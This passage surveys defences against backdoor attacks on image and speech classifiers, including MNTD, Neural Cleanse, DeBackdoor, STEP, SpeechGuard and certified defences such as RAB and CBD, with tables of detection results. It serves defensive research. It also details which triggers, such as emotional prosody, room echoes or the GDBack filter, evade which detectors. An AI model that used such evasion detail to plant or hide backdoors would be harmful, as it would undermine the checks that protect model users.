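Xu and colleagues adapted spectral signatures and STRIP to whole models by scoring every training example and using the average as the model's score. For activation clustering, they used a score that the method already gives to a whole dataset. Averaging is a particular problem for spectral signatures because the average outlier score mainly measures how widely the features spread, which also varies among clean models.

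The poisoning rates also put spectral signatures at a disadvantage. In a balanced ten-class dataset, each class has 10% of the original examples. Every poisoned copy carries the target label, so at rates above 10%, the poisoned copies outnumber the clean examples of that class. Rates drawn evenly from 5% to 50% exceed 10% in nearly nine out of ten models. The method's proof requires the poisoned examples to be a minority of the class, so its low scores are poor evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who poisons fewer examples.

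Neural Cleanse was designed to examine whole models and detect small patches with one target label, so its failure on CIFAR-10 patches is more surprising. It possibly failed because the clean models were only 61% accurate. In such poor models, a small pattern may be enough to push most images into some class, and the true target label would then no longer stand out.

Neural Cleanse can detect models backdoored with blends, even though a blend covers the whole input. It only needs to find some small pattern that leads to the target label, whether or not that pattern is the attacker's, and training on a blend may create one by accident.

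### Triggers outside the shadow models' range

The defender's shadow models included both patches and blends, so the main comparison gave MNTD an advantage. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested it on triggers absent from the shadow models. For five larger shapes, such as an apple, a heart and a diagonal line, its AUC was 96.73% to 99.93% on MNIST and 89.38% to 97.57% on CIFAR-10. For a speech trigger that set samples at the beginning, middle and end of a clip to a constant value, the AUC was 93.21%.

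All-to-all backdoors produced a larger difference between detectors:

| Detector | MNIST, all-to-all | CIFAR-10, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100.00% | 77.41% |
| Neural Cleanse | 51.46% | 52.34% |
| Spectral signatures | 84.36% | 50% or less |
| STRIP | 62.60% | 50% or less |
| MNTD, full | 99.95% | 98.62% |

Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail on the all-to-all attack, as expected from their assumptions. Neural Cleanse, for example, falls from 92.43% on ordinary patch triggers on MNIST to near chance. There is no equivalent result for speech because the all-to-all attack had a low success rate on Speech Commands.

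MNTD also detected backdoors that the attacker had planted without poisoning the original training set, with AUCs of 92.78% to 99.99% on the two image datasets. It did less well when the suspect model had an unfamiliar design. On a dog-versus-cat task, Xu and colleagues trained shadow models with five network designs and tested on a sixth. The AUC was 81% to 90%, from only 16 backdoored and 16 clean models per design. They also replaced the defender's CIFAR-10 images with images from roughly matching TinyImageNet classes, which lowered the AUC from 91.95% to 83.41% for patches but only from 95.45% to 93.78% for blends.

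### DeBackdoor

A defender who can't train thousands of models can search for the trigger directly. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a few clean images and no access to the model's weights. The defender lists broad families of trigger, such as patches, blends and warps. For each family and each possible target label, the program starts with a random trigger, makes small changes and keeps those that bring more images closer to that label.

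Attack success alone is a poor guide for this search, because a small improvement in the trigger usually changes no labels at all. Popovic and colleagues therefore give partial credit for near misses. If d is the model's score for the target label minus its highest score for any other label, they maximise:

average over images of 1 / (1 + e^(−k·d))

An image on the boundary between the two labels contributes 0.5, and the constant k controls how steeply the contribution rises across that boundary. The program sometimes accepts a worse trigger, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. A model is usually flagged if its final score exceeds 95%.

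Unlike Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor doesn't need the target label to be an outlier. It can also treat a large trigger as evidence of a backdoor, within limits. On 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, it perfectly separated clean models from those backdoored with blended triggers. It did equally well with patches except on MNIST, where the AUC fell to 90%. The contest included patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels, large enough to make one 28 × 28 digit look like another, so DeBackdoor could find "triggers" even for clean models. MNTD did worse than DeBackdoor in the contest, and Popovic and colleagues think its shadow models did not resemble the contest's backdoored models closely enough.

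They also compared DeBackdoor with older detectors on other networks, using published figures for most of those detectors. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector found, at false positive rates of at most 5%. ImageNet-R here is a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: patch | Neural Cleanse: blend | STRIP: patch | STRIP: blend | DeBackdoor: patch | DeBackdoor: blend |
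|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 90% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 70% | 89% | 92% | 100% | 90% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% | 97% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| ImageNet-R | 75% | 68% | 44% | 53% | 100% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse does far better on CIFAR-10 here than in the tests by Xu and colleagues, which supports the idea that the network they used caused part of its failure there. Whether patches or blends are easier to detect again depends on the dataset.

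Other properties of the trigger affect detection much more. When the trigger was a photo filter, Neural Cleanse detected 13% to 51% of the backdoored models and STRIP detected 0% to 34%. When a trigger worked on only one class of image, Neural Cleanse detected at most 33% and STRIP at most 11%, whether the trigger was a patch, a blend or a filter. DeBackdoor still detected 74% to 100% of those models.

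DeBackdoor's results depend on the defender's list of trigger families. To find warps, for example, the program searched the same range of grid sizes that the attack's inventors had used. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a template for it. A failed search also doesn't rule out a backdoor, whereas certified detection can offer guarantees under stated conditions.

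### What recent evaluations cover

Most of these tests use small images and familiar triggers, and so does most of the wider literature. In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. Patches and blends were the most common attacks. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who adapts to them. Such testing is important because even a version of MNTD hardened against these attackers lost an average of eight points of AUC on the image and speech tasks.

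Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, all on images. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors found successful patch backdoors in several kinds of network. They missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack, so testing only patch backdoors would have overstated the detectors' performance.

In tests of spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average attack success after the method had removed suspicious images was 41.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95.3% at 20%. Some of that increase occurs because attacks are stronger at higher poisoning rates. But an attack that changes labels at a 20% rate also puts 10,000 poisoned images in a target class with only 500 clean ones. The clean images are then the outliers, and the method may remove them instead.

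### Other patterns can activate the same backdoor

Searches like Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor can succeed without finding the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They averaged a model's internal features over clean images and over the same images with the trigger, then took the difference as the "backdoor direction". Moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%.

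Next, they searched for new changes to each image that would produce the target label and move the image's features in that direction. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the new changes succeeded on 89% to 100% of images in models with patch backdoors and on 94% to 100% in models with blend backdoors.

Two existing repair methods cut the success rates of the original patches, blends and other triggers on CIFAR-10 models to between 8% and 21%, but newly computed patterns still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. A low success rate for the known trigger is therefore weak evidence that a repair has removed the backdoor.

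However, these figures probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived. The search makes a separate pattern for each image, much like an adversarial example, so it might partly succeed on a model without a backdoor. The paper applies the original triggers to clean models but reports no targeted search on those models, so it doesn't show how much of the 63% to 87% comes from the backdoor.

In the DeBackdoor tests, Popovic and colleagues searched for one fixed noise pattern in models whose real trigger was different for every image. The best pattern's average score was 59% to 99% in backdoored models and 10% to 16% in clean ones. Training with the varying triggers had also created a simpler, fixed trigger, which the detector could find without knowing the attacker's generator.

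## Detecting triggers in speech recordings

A defender who can't inspect a speech model can still test each incoming recording for a trigger, even without an example of one. The usual method is to alter the recording in several ways, run each version through the model and compare the labels. Tests on clean recordings show how often these changes normally alter the label. A trigger can make the label change less often than normal if it overrides the rest of the recording, or more often if a slight distortion stops it from working.

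### Adapting image tests to sound

Researchers developed most of these tests for images. STRIP overlays other images on the input and flags the input if the predictions barely vary. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, adapted it to sound by adding 100 other clips to the recording, one at a time. They tested it on ten spoken digits, with background noise as the trigger. When they set the threshold to flag 3% of clean clips, the test missed 5.3% of triggered clips with a network that takes raw audio samples and 5.5% with one that takes spectrograms. Many of the clips missed with the raw-sample network had failed to produce the target label, and excluding them lowers that network's miss rate to 3.6%.

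Simply adding two clips ignores their loudness. A loud overlay can drown out the trigger, and a quiet one may hardly affect the speech. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, therefore adjust each overlay p to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio of q decibels, treating the recording x as the signal:

x' = x + α·p, where α = √( ‖x‖₂² / (10^(q/10)·‖p‖₂²) )

They use q = 10, which gives the overlay a tenth of the recording's power. If the overlay originally has four times the recording's power, α is about 0.16.

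SCALE-UP multiplies every value in the input by each of several factors and flags the input if the label stays unusually stable across the scaled copies. But many speech models first adjust every recording to a standard loudness, which cancels the scaling.

NEO covers parts of the input and looks for unusual changes in the label. The equivalent for a recording is to replace short intervals with noise. This can work only if the trigger is confined to a short interval and the noise covers it.

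TeCo corrupts an input in several ways at increasing strengths and compares how much of each corruption it takes to change the predicted label. In audio, it is hard to find corruptions that affect triggers and ordinary speech differently and in a consistent direction.

### STEP

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, designed a test for speech that combines two measurements. To find labels that are too stable, they mix the recording x with a randomly chosen clean clip r:

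x' = α·x + (1 − α)·r

For each of three values of α, the method uses five clips and records how often the label changes. As in STRIP, a dominant trigger should keep producing the target label.

To find labels that change too easily, one detection method applies 11 distortions that preserve the words and the speaker's identity. These include added noise, simulated room echoes, echo removal, resampling, changes of speed and a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. A clean recording should usually keep its label, but a trigger that depends on exact acoustic details may stop working, so the label returns to the correct one.

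Two detectors trained only on clean recordings turn these results into suspicion scores, one for mixing (s_mix) and one for distortion (s_dist), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − β)·s_dist + β·s_mix, where β = (1/σ²_mix) / (1/σ²_dist + 1/σ²_mix)

Each σ² is the variance of that score on clean recordings, so the steadier score gets more weight. If the variances are 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for distortion, β is 0.8.

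The defender needs to see only the model's final label, not its probabilities, weights or training data. Each test takes 26 queries in addition to the original one. The defender also needs a set of clean recordings and has to measure every new model's responses to them.

In the main experiment, a speaker-recognition network called x-vector identified 251 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data with each of seven triggers in turn. Every attack succeeded at least 95.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

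The table gives detection AUC, except in the last column, which gives STEP's equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of triggered recordings STEP misses equals the share of clean recordings it flags.

| Trigger | STRIP | NEO | SCALE-UP | TeCo | STEP | STEP equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 48.91% | 50.05% | 8.82% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
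| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 47.27% | 49.99% | 85.36% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Natural sound | 100.00% | 50.14% | 50.00% | 10.34% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Spectral change (raised pitch and a masked sound) | 91.61% | 49.82% | 50.00% | 16.40% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Music-style effect | 88.42% | 50.17% | 50.00% | 21.04% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| Room response | 76.23% | 50.44% | 50.01% | 4.77% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Emotional prosody | 76.56% | 50.16% | 50.01% | 13.02% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
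| Average | 90.39% | 49.56% | 50.01% | 22.82% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

At the average equal error rate, a service that receives 1,000 clean recordings a day would raise about 45 false alarms. The trigger labelled "ultrasonic" may not be ultrasonic, because LibriSpeech's 16 kHz sampling rate is too low to represent the 21 kHz tone that Koffas and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues must have changed either the rate or the tone.

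STRIP detects the three added sounds almost perfectly but does much worse on room echoes and emotional speech. *EmoBack* (2024) also found the audio version of STRIP ineffective against emotional triggers in speaker identification. When two voices are mixed, a separate sound can dominate the mixture, but the effect of a room or an emotion is easily lost. STEP's mixing measurement has the same weakness and alone scored only 57% on emotional speech and 58% on room echoes. Using only its distortions, STEP scored 94% on both, but only 90% on the sine tone.

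SCALE-UP failed on every trigger because the network normalised loudness. In a separate test on a speaker-verification system that did not normalise loudness, SCALE-UP's AUC was above 98%.

NEO also failed on every trigger. Wang and colleagues point out that covering 100 milliseconds can't remove an effect that runs through the whole recording. This doesn't explain the failure on added sounds if those sounds were short. LibriSpeech's training recordings average about 13 seconds, so ten intervals of 100 milliseconds would usually miss a brief sound. A test with more or longer intervals might do better.

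TeCo's AUC of 4.77% on room echoes means that it almost always ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing its scores would raise that AUC to about 95% but lower the AUC for the ultrasonic tone from 85% to 15%, so a defender would have to know the kind of trigger to decide whether to reverse them.

The explanation for STEP's success is less certain than its scores. Wang and colleagues think TeCo's scores are reversed because its corruptions disturb ordinary speech more than they disturb the triggers. STEP's distortions are supposed to detect the opposite, that triggers are more fragile than ordinary speech.

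STEP's detectors may in fact flag stability in both measurements. They are linear one-class support vector machines, which separate the clean examples from the point where every input to the detector is zero, meaning that the label never changed. Unless the researchers transformed these inputs first, such a detector rates examples with fewer label changes as more anomalous and could miss a fragile trigger.

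The choice of clean recordings may also have made detection easier. The paper describes a test on LibriSpeech's standard test set, which contains none of the 251 training speakers. If the clean recordings came from there, the network could not have identified their speakers, and the labels it gave them would probably have changed unusually easily.

STEP worked about equally well on another speaker-recognition network, where its average AUC was 98.32%, and on an x-vector network trained on keywords, where it was 97.5%. Its AUC fell to 92.6% and 91.5% on two simpler keyword networks. STEP reached 99.8% in the speaker-verification test, but that test used only one trigger, which was equivalent to a sine tone.

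### SpeechGuard

Xin and Lv posted *SpeechGuard* in July 2026, but it is the accepted version of a 2024 conference paper, so it predates STEP. *SpeechGuard* first tests each recording with their loudness-adjusted version of STRIP, then tries to remove the trigger from any recording it flags. The test needs the model's probabilities as well as its label.

The experiments used ten keywords from Speech Commands and the ten spoken digits of AudioMNIST, with a convolutional network and an LSTM for each dataset. The triggers were random noise, environmental noise such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz pulse described as ultrasonic, although that frequency is well within human hearing. With 1% of the training data poisoned, every attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

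The false rejection rate is the same as the false positive rate, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered recordings that the test misses. Xin and Lv used 1,000 clean recordings to set the threshold for a chosen false rejection rate. The table shows the false acceptance rate at two false rejection rates.

| Network | Trigger | Keywords, 1% false rejection | Keywords, 5% false rejection | Digits, 1% false rejection | Digits, 5% false rejection |
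|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | Environmental noise | 1.50% | 0.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional | 6 kHz pulse | 0.70% | 0.10% | 1.50% | 0.10% |
| LSTM | Random noise | 2.90% | 2.55% | 5.85% | 5.55% |
| LSTM | Environmental noise | 16.10% | 6.50% | 11.40% | 10.00% |
| LSTM | 6 kHz pulse | 9.95% | 5.20% | 7.30% | 6.30% |

The network affects detection more than the trigger does. Xin and Lv don't compare their test with the original STRIP, so their results don't show how much the loudness adjustment helps. All three triggers are separate sounds, the kind that STRIP already detected well in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

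To repair a flagged recording, Xin and Lv convert it to a spectrogram and use a small network to predict which cells contain more speech energy than trigger energy. They keep those cells, set the rest to zero and convert the result back to sound. The attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. When the trigger was environmental noise or the pulse, the model then recognised 86% to 95% of the words correctly. For random noise on keywords, it recognised only 61%, because the noise spreads over the whole spectrogram and removing it also removes speech.

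The repair harms clean recordings in much the same way. When Xin and Lv applied the random-noise repair to clean keywords, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 60.4%. At a false rejection rate of 5%, only one clean recording in 20 would go through the repair, so overall accuracy would fall by about two percentage points.

Training the repair network is a bigger obstacle. Xin and Lv compared 100 flagged recordings with their clean versions to calculate which cells to keep. A real defender wouldn't normally have the same utterance without the trigger, and a different recording of the same word wouldn't line up exactly with the flagged one.

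### Playback and noisy speech

Xin and Lv tested only digital recordings. Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and recorded them on three phones. For each of two tasks, they played ten recordings with each of three triggers (the sine tone, the natural sound and the room response), which gave 180 recordings across the three phones. STEP detected every recording in which the attack still worked.

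However, all 180 recordings contained triggers. Without clean speech played and recorded in the same way, the false alarm rate for these conditions can't be measured. Playback adds noise and echoes, so a threshold set on clean digital files might also flag ordinary replayed speech.

Clean speech recorded on a noisy street or with a poor microphone could cause the same problem. Neither paper reports separate false alarm rates for such recordings. The defender could collect reference recordings under the same conditions, but a system used in many places would need a varied set, and more variation among clean recordings would make triggers harder to distinguish.

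### Filtering and voice-activity detection

A defender can also clean every recording without first deciding whether it is suspicious. The 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* describes a defence that removes frequencies outside the normal range of the human voice. This can remove an ultrasonic tone, but not a whistle or a car horn at the same frequencies as speech.

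Voice-activity detection separates sounds by time instead of frequency. The software cuts a recording into short chunks, estimates whether each contains speech, discards those that seem not to and joins the rest. *Hidden in Plain Sound* tested one such program, Silero, with backdoored versions of the transcription model Whisper. Silero almost eliminated attacks that used a finger snap or the sound of a hydraulic lift. In the worst case, a car horn straight after speech, it reduced the attack's success rate only from about 90% to about 60%. Silero's estimate for each chunk depends partly on earlier chunks, so a long sentence may make the sound that follows it seem more like speech.

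Removing more chunks also removes more real speech. The paper's recommended settings raised the share of words Whisper got wrong from 1% to 4%, and the harshest settings raised it to as much as 9.5%. If the trigger overlaps a word, discarding that chunk removes the word too.

Even a separate piece of audio can be hard to remove if it resembles speech or silence. In *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023) added about 0.04 seconds of silence or repeated audio to the end of a recording as a trigger. Two voice-activity detectors, including Silero, missed the change in the two recordings shown in the paper. *Hidden in Plain Sound* objects that Ye and colleagues apparently used the detectors' default settings, although the choice of settings matters a great deal.

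### Triggers carried by the voice

Both methods work by discarding parts of the recording that aren't needed to recognize the speech. A trigger such as a raised pitch, an emotional tone or a room's echoes changes the speech itself, so there is no separate part to discard.

The trigger in *GDBack*, a filter that delays some frequencies more than others, is hard to remove. When everything above 3.4 kHz was removed, a speaker-identification network called RawNet3 kept 94.1% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time. On two other networks, the same step cut clean accuracy to below 14%, while attack success stayed above 96%. Applying the exact inverse of the filter disabled the backdoor, but a defender would have to know which filter the attacker used.

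Defenders may be able to detect a trigger even when they can't remove it. When *GDBack* added music at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, accuracy on clean speech fell from 98.9% to 28.7%, while attack success fell only from 99.7% to 97.0%. The music therefore changed most clean labels but few triggered ones, and overlay tests use this difference to detect triggers. *GDBack* doesn't try such a test, and STEP appeared eight months earlier, so it couldn't include this trigger.

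Krčo and colleagues, who used a person's natural voice as the trigger, tested software that disguises the speaker's voice before Whisper transcribes it. Without the disguise, the backdoor worked on 55% of one target speaker's recordings and 66% of another's. One disguise method reduced these rates to 7% and 3%. But when the attacker had included disguised speech in training, the backdoor worked on 53% to 99% of disguised recordings, depending on the speaker and the method. This defence also can't protect speaker identification, which relies on the speaker's undisguised voice.

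Retraining Whisper on other people's clean speech worked better, reducing the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.3%. Retraining was much less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes sound directly, where one set of clean speech reduced the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%.

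## Guarantees that depend on the trigger's L2 norm

A detector that does well on known triggers can still miss a new one. Some researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that hold for every trigger below a certain L2 norm, whatever its pattern. Most of these guarantees use randomized smoothing, originally a defense against adversarial examples.

### How noise limits the effect of a small change

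To smooth a classifier, a defender makes many copies of an input, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. The noise has mean zero and the same standard deviation, σ, for every value.

If two inputs differ by a perturbation δ, their noisy copies form two clouds of the same shape, with centres ‖δ‖₂ apart. When this distance is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that most noisy copies could have come from either input. Any classifier's votes on the two inputs must then be similar.

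The L2 norm is the right measure because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions. The clouds differ only along the straight line between their centres, so it makes no difference whether δ is one bright pixel or a faint pattern over the whole image. If a label gets a share p of the votes for one input, its share for the other is at least:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If a label gets 90% of the votes, a change with a norm of σ/2 can reduce its share to 78% at worst, and one with a norm of σ can reduce it to 61%. At 1.28σ the worst case is 50%, and beyond that another label could win. The largest change that cannot alter the result has a norm of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the winning label's share. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) notes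 that a larger σ gives more protection but can make the model less accurate.

The noise has to be much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.2, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 11, but a 90% vote protects only against changes with a norm of at most 0.26. Most of the noise is perpendicular to the trigger, and it typically moves the image by only about 0.2 in the trigger's direction.

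### RAB

In RAB, Weber and colleagues apply this argument to the training data. A training set is also an array of numbers, and a trigger changes some of them. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r examples, the L2 norm of the total change is √r·‖δ‖₂.

The defender adds noise to every training example, trains a model on the result and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The models then vote on each test input. If pA is a lower limit on the winning label's share and pB an upper limit on the runner-up's, the guarantee holds when:

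‖δ‖₂ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.2, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.256/√r:

| Poisoned examples (r) | Largest trigger norm covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 |
| 6 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 |

The bound covers a trigger with an L2 norm of 0.1 in at most six poisoned examples. With 1,000 poisoned examples, the largest trigger it covers in a saved image changes four values by one level out of 255 each.

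Weber and colleagues prove that vote shares alone cannot give a better bound. A defender can cover larger triggers by adding more noise, but the models then learn less from the images. In their tests, stronger noise lowered the share of images covered at small norms and raised it at larger ones. Closer agreement between the models also allows larger triggers to be covered, but the gain is limited because the defender has to allow for chance in the vote. With 1,000 models and an error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote lets the defender conclude only that pA is at least about 99.3%. At σ = 0.2, the bound then covers a trigger of norm 0.1 in at most 24 examples.

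Models trained on noisy images tend to do badly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues give each model a fixed noise pattern, generated from the model's own file, and add it to every test input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the guarantee holds and the label is correct. In one test on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the noise raised certified accuracy at small norms from around 20% to around 80%.

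RAB guarantees only that a triggered test input gets the same label as it would if the training images had never contained the trigger. The changed labels stay in the training set. If an attacker puts stickers on stop signs and labels them as speed limits, RAB cancels the effect of the stickers, but the models still learn from the mislabelled stop signs. The test input also keeps its trigger, which might fool even a clean model. To know whether the guarantee applies, the defender has to assume a maximum trigger norm and a maximum number of poisoned examples.

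The main tests used triggers with an L2 norm of 0.1. The researchers took models already trained on other data and trained them further on 1% of ImageNette, 0.1% of MNIST (60 images) or 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images). They set σ to 0.5 for MNIST and 0.2 for the other two, and used 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. The table gives certified accuracy and, in brackets, the share of images that RAB classified correctly.

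| Dataset | One pixel | Four pixels | Blended noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.5% (41.2%) | 24.1% (40.7%) | 23.1% (39.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5% (42.9%) | 24.1% (42.8%) | 24.1% (42.8%) |
| ImageNette | 15.9% (38.6%) | 12.6% (38.4%) | 9.2% (29.9%) |

These figures cover only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, so that model's figures would all be zero. RAB lowered accuracy on clean images by less than four percentage points.

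The three triggers give almost the same certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, as expected from a bound that does not depend on the trigger's pattern. The differences are larger on ImageNette, possibly because each trigger fooled the ordinary model on different images.

Weber and colleagues don't state how many training images they poisoned for this table. That is a serious omission because the bound depends on that number, and even six images are 12% of a set of 50.

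A norm of 0.1 is also very small for a backdoor trigger. Separate tests used differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example. A one-pixel trigger with this norm, added to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, succeeded on only 14.1% of images. With a norm of 1 and 10% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded on 95.7%.

Methods without guarantees sometimes did better than RAB. Removing suspicious examples by activation clustering gave 57% to 64% accuracy on the triggered MNIST images, compared with about 40% for RAB, but it did worse than RAB on CIFAR-10.

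Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the smoothed vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by comparing it with stored examples. This removes the need to train hundreds of models. Certified accuracy was 33% to 42% on a spam-filtering task but stayed below 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise images.

### Covering labels and test inputs as well

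*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presented an earlier method that did cover changed labels. It randomly altered the training pixels, training labels and test image, then counted how many changes by an attacker the vote could tolerate. This count limits the L0 norm of the attacker's changes rather than the L2 norm.

Wang and colleagues tested the smoothing method on an easy task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in black-and-white images, with 100 training examples and 10,000 networks. For 36% of test images, the method guaranteed a correct answer after any two changes. Even the smallest ordinary backdoor attack needs three changes: one pixel and one label in a training example, and one pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues conclude that the smoothing methods of the time had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

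*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a more practical way to cover the training data and the test input together. One version splits the training data into N parts, trains a model on each and smooths the test input with noise. The attacker may change r training examples in any way, including their labels, so the trigger's norm matters only in the test input. If that norm is ρ, the paper's result for Gaussian noise implies that the winning label keeps a share of at least:

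(1 − r/N) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − pA)/(1 − r/N)) − ρ/σ )

Suppose there are 100 parts, the winning label has 95% of the votes, and the attacker changes ten examples. The changes can affect at most ten of the 100 models, so the label's share falls to 85% at worst. If the test input also contains a trigger with a norm of σ/2, the share falls to 78%, and the label still wins.

This version can't give any guarantee if the attacker could have affected half of the models. The paper uses 100 parts for CIFAR-10, so the guarantee can hold only if the attacker changes fewer than 50 examples. Fifty examples are 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, which is the lowest poisoning rate in *BackdoorBench*. The paper also certifies differentially private training against attackers who add or remove examples, but this requires training many models.

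### CBD

All these methods require control over training, so they cannot help someone who receives a finished model. Xiang, Xiong and Li designed CBD (certified backdoor detector) for that case, where the attacker may have controlled the whole training process and the defender has only the model and a small set of clean examples.

CBD examines how the model labels noisy copies of ordinary images. The defender picks one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of it and records the share that gets each label. The defender then averages each label's share over the chosen images. The highest average is the model's local dominant probability.

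If a model with four classes correctly labels nearly all the noisy copies, each label gets about a quarter of the total, so the local dominant probability is about 0.25. If the model has a backdoor with target label 4, and half of the noisy copies of images from the other three classes get that label, the average for label 4 is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.625.

If a trigger works reliably in noisy conditions, most noisy copies of a triggered image get the target label. If the trigger also has a small L2 norm, the noisy copies of the original image overlap heavily with those of the triggered one. Many of the original image's copies then get the target label too, even though none of them contains the trigger.

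To set a threshold, the defender trains clean shadow models on the small set of examples and calculates the same statistic for each. With 100 shadow models and a 5% significance level, CBD flags a suspect model whose value is higher than the 95th lowest. Shadow models trained on little data sometimes have unusually high values, so the defender may first discard the highest 10% or 20%. Discarding 20 of the 100 lowers the threshold to the 76th lowest value.

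Setting the threshold this way, a form of conformal prediction, also limits false positives. As the number of shadow models grows, the upper limit on the false positive rate approaches 5% if none are discarded and 24% if a fifth are. This limit assumes that the shadow models' values tend to be at least as high as those of properly trained clean models, which was true in all four datasets tested.

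CBD is certain to detect an attack if:

Δ < σ·( Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S) )

Δ is the trigger's largest L2 norm on any of the chosen images, and S is the threshold from the shadow models. π measures how well the trigger withstands noise. For each chosen image with the trigger added, a certain share of noisy copies get the target label, and π is the lowest of these shares. With S = 0.5 and σ = 1.14, the value used for CIFAR-10, Δ must be below 1.46 if π is 0.9 and below 0.29 if π is 0.6.

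The condition describes which attacks CBD is guaranteed to detect, but a defender can't check it on a suspect model because calculating π and Δ requires the trigger. A model that passes the test may therefore still have a backdoor.

### Results for random triggers

Xiang, Xiong and Li first tested CBD on their random triggers with norms of up to 0.75, then on stronger ones with norms from 0.75 to 1.5. "Guaranteed" means that the attack met the condition above.

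| Dataset | Norm up to 0.75: detected | Norm up to 0.75: guaranteed | Norm 0.75 to 1.5: detected | Norm 0.75 to 1.5: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 68% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 84% | 28% |

For the smaller triggers, false positive rates were 0% on traffic signs and house numbers, 6% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on TinyImageNet. These are the best results over a range of noise levels and discard rates, so a defender who must choose the settings in advance might do worse.

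Larger triggers reduced the guaranteed share on three datasets, as the condition implies. On CIFAR-10 the share rose slightly, and on TinyImageNet CBD detected more of the larger triggers than of the smaller ones. Xiang, Xiong and Li found that larger triggers sometimes withstand noise better, perhaps because the image's own features interfere less with learning them.

### Results for patches, chessboards and blends

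They also trained 20 models for each of three familiar triggers on three datasets and compared CBD with Neural Cleanse, MNTD and K-Arm, another detector that searches for triggers. For the results in the table, CBD discards the highest fifth of the shadow models' values. The figure in brackets is the guaranteed share.

| Dataset | Models tested | Poisoning rate | CBD | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | MNTD |
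|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Patch | 7.8% | 90% (15%) | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| Traffic signs | Chessboard | 7.8% | 95% (85%) | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Blend | 7.8% | 95% (35%) | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Clean (false positives) | – | 0% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| House numbers | Patch | 0.4% | 95% (65%) | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| House numbers | Chessboard | 2.7% | 100% (100%) | 100% | 70% | 10% |
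| House numbers | Blend | 2.7% | 90% (80%) | 95% | 40% | 15% |
| House numbers | Clean (false positives) | – | 0% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
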